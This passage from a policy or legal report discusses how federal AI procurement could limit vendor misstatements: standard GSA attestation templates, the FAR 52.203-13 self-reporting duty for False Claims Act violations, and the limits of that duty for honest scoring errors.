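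Vendors could move awkward facts into the section with less liability. For example, a vendor could write "We expect our filters to cover all traffic" as a forecast while already knowing that they do not. A standard form would help because every vendor would have to answer the same factual questions, with less room to choose the wording. The Business Software Alliance itself asked GSA for a standard attestation template. GSA could use one to ask for the model's version and the date of the last safety test.

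A standard clause in larger federal contracts, FAR 52.203-13, already requires contractors to report themselves. A contractor must promptly tell the agency's inspector general in writing when it has credible evidence that an employee, agent or subcontractor has violated the FCA in connection with the contract. The government can suspend or debar a company whose senior managers knowingly fail to do this. A vendor that finds proof of an invented test score therefore cannot just keep quiet and hope that no whistleblower comes forward. Reporting it may also earn the vendor credit in a settlement.

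The duty does not cover most of what agencies would want to know about AI. An honest scoring error is not an FCA violation, and neither is a dangerous capability that the vendor never denied. A company also has some time to investigate before its evidence becomes credible. In the Alder 4 certificate, the vendor promises to correct any error within seven days and before the next invoice, so the agency would learn of an ordinary mistake much sooner.
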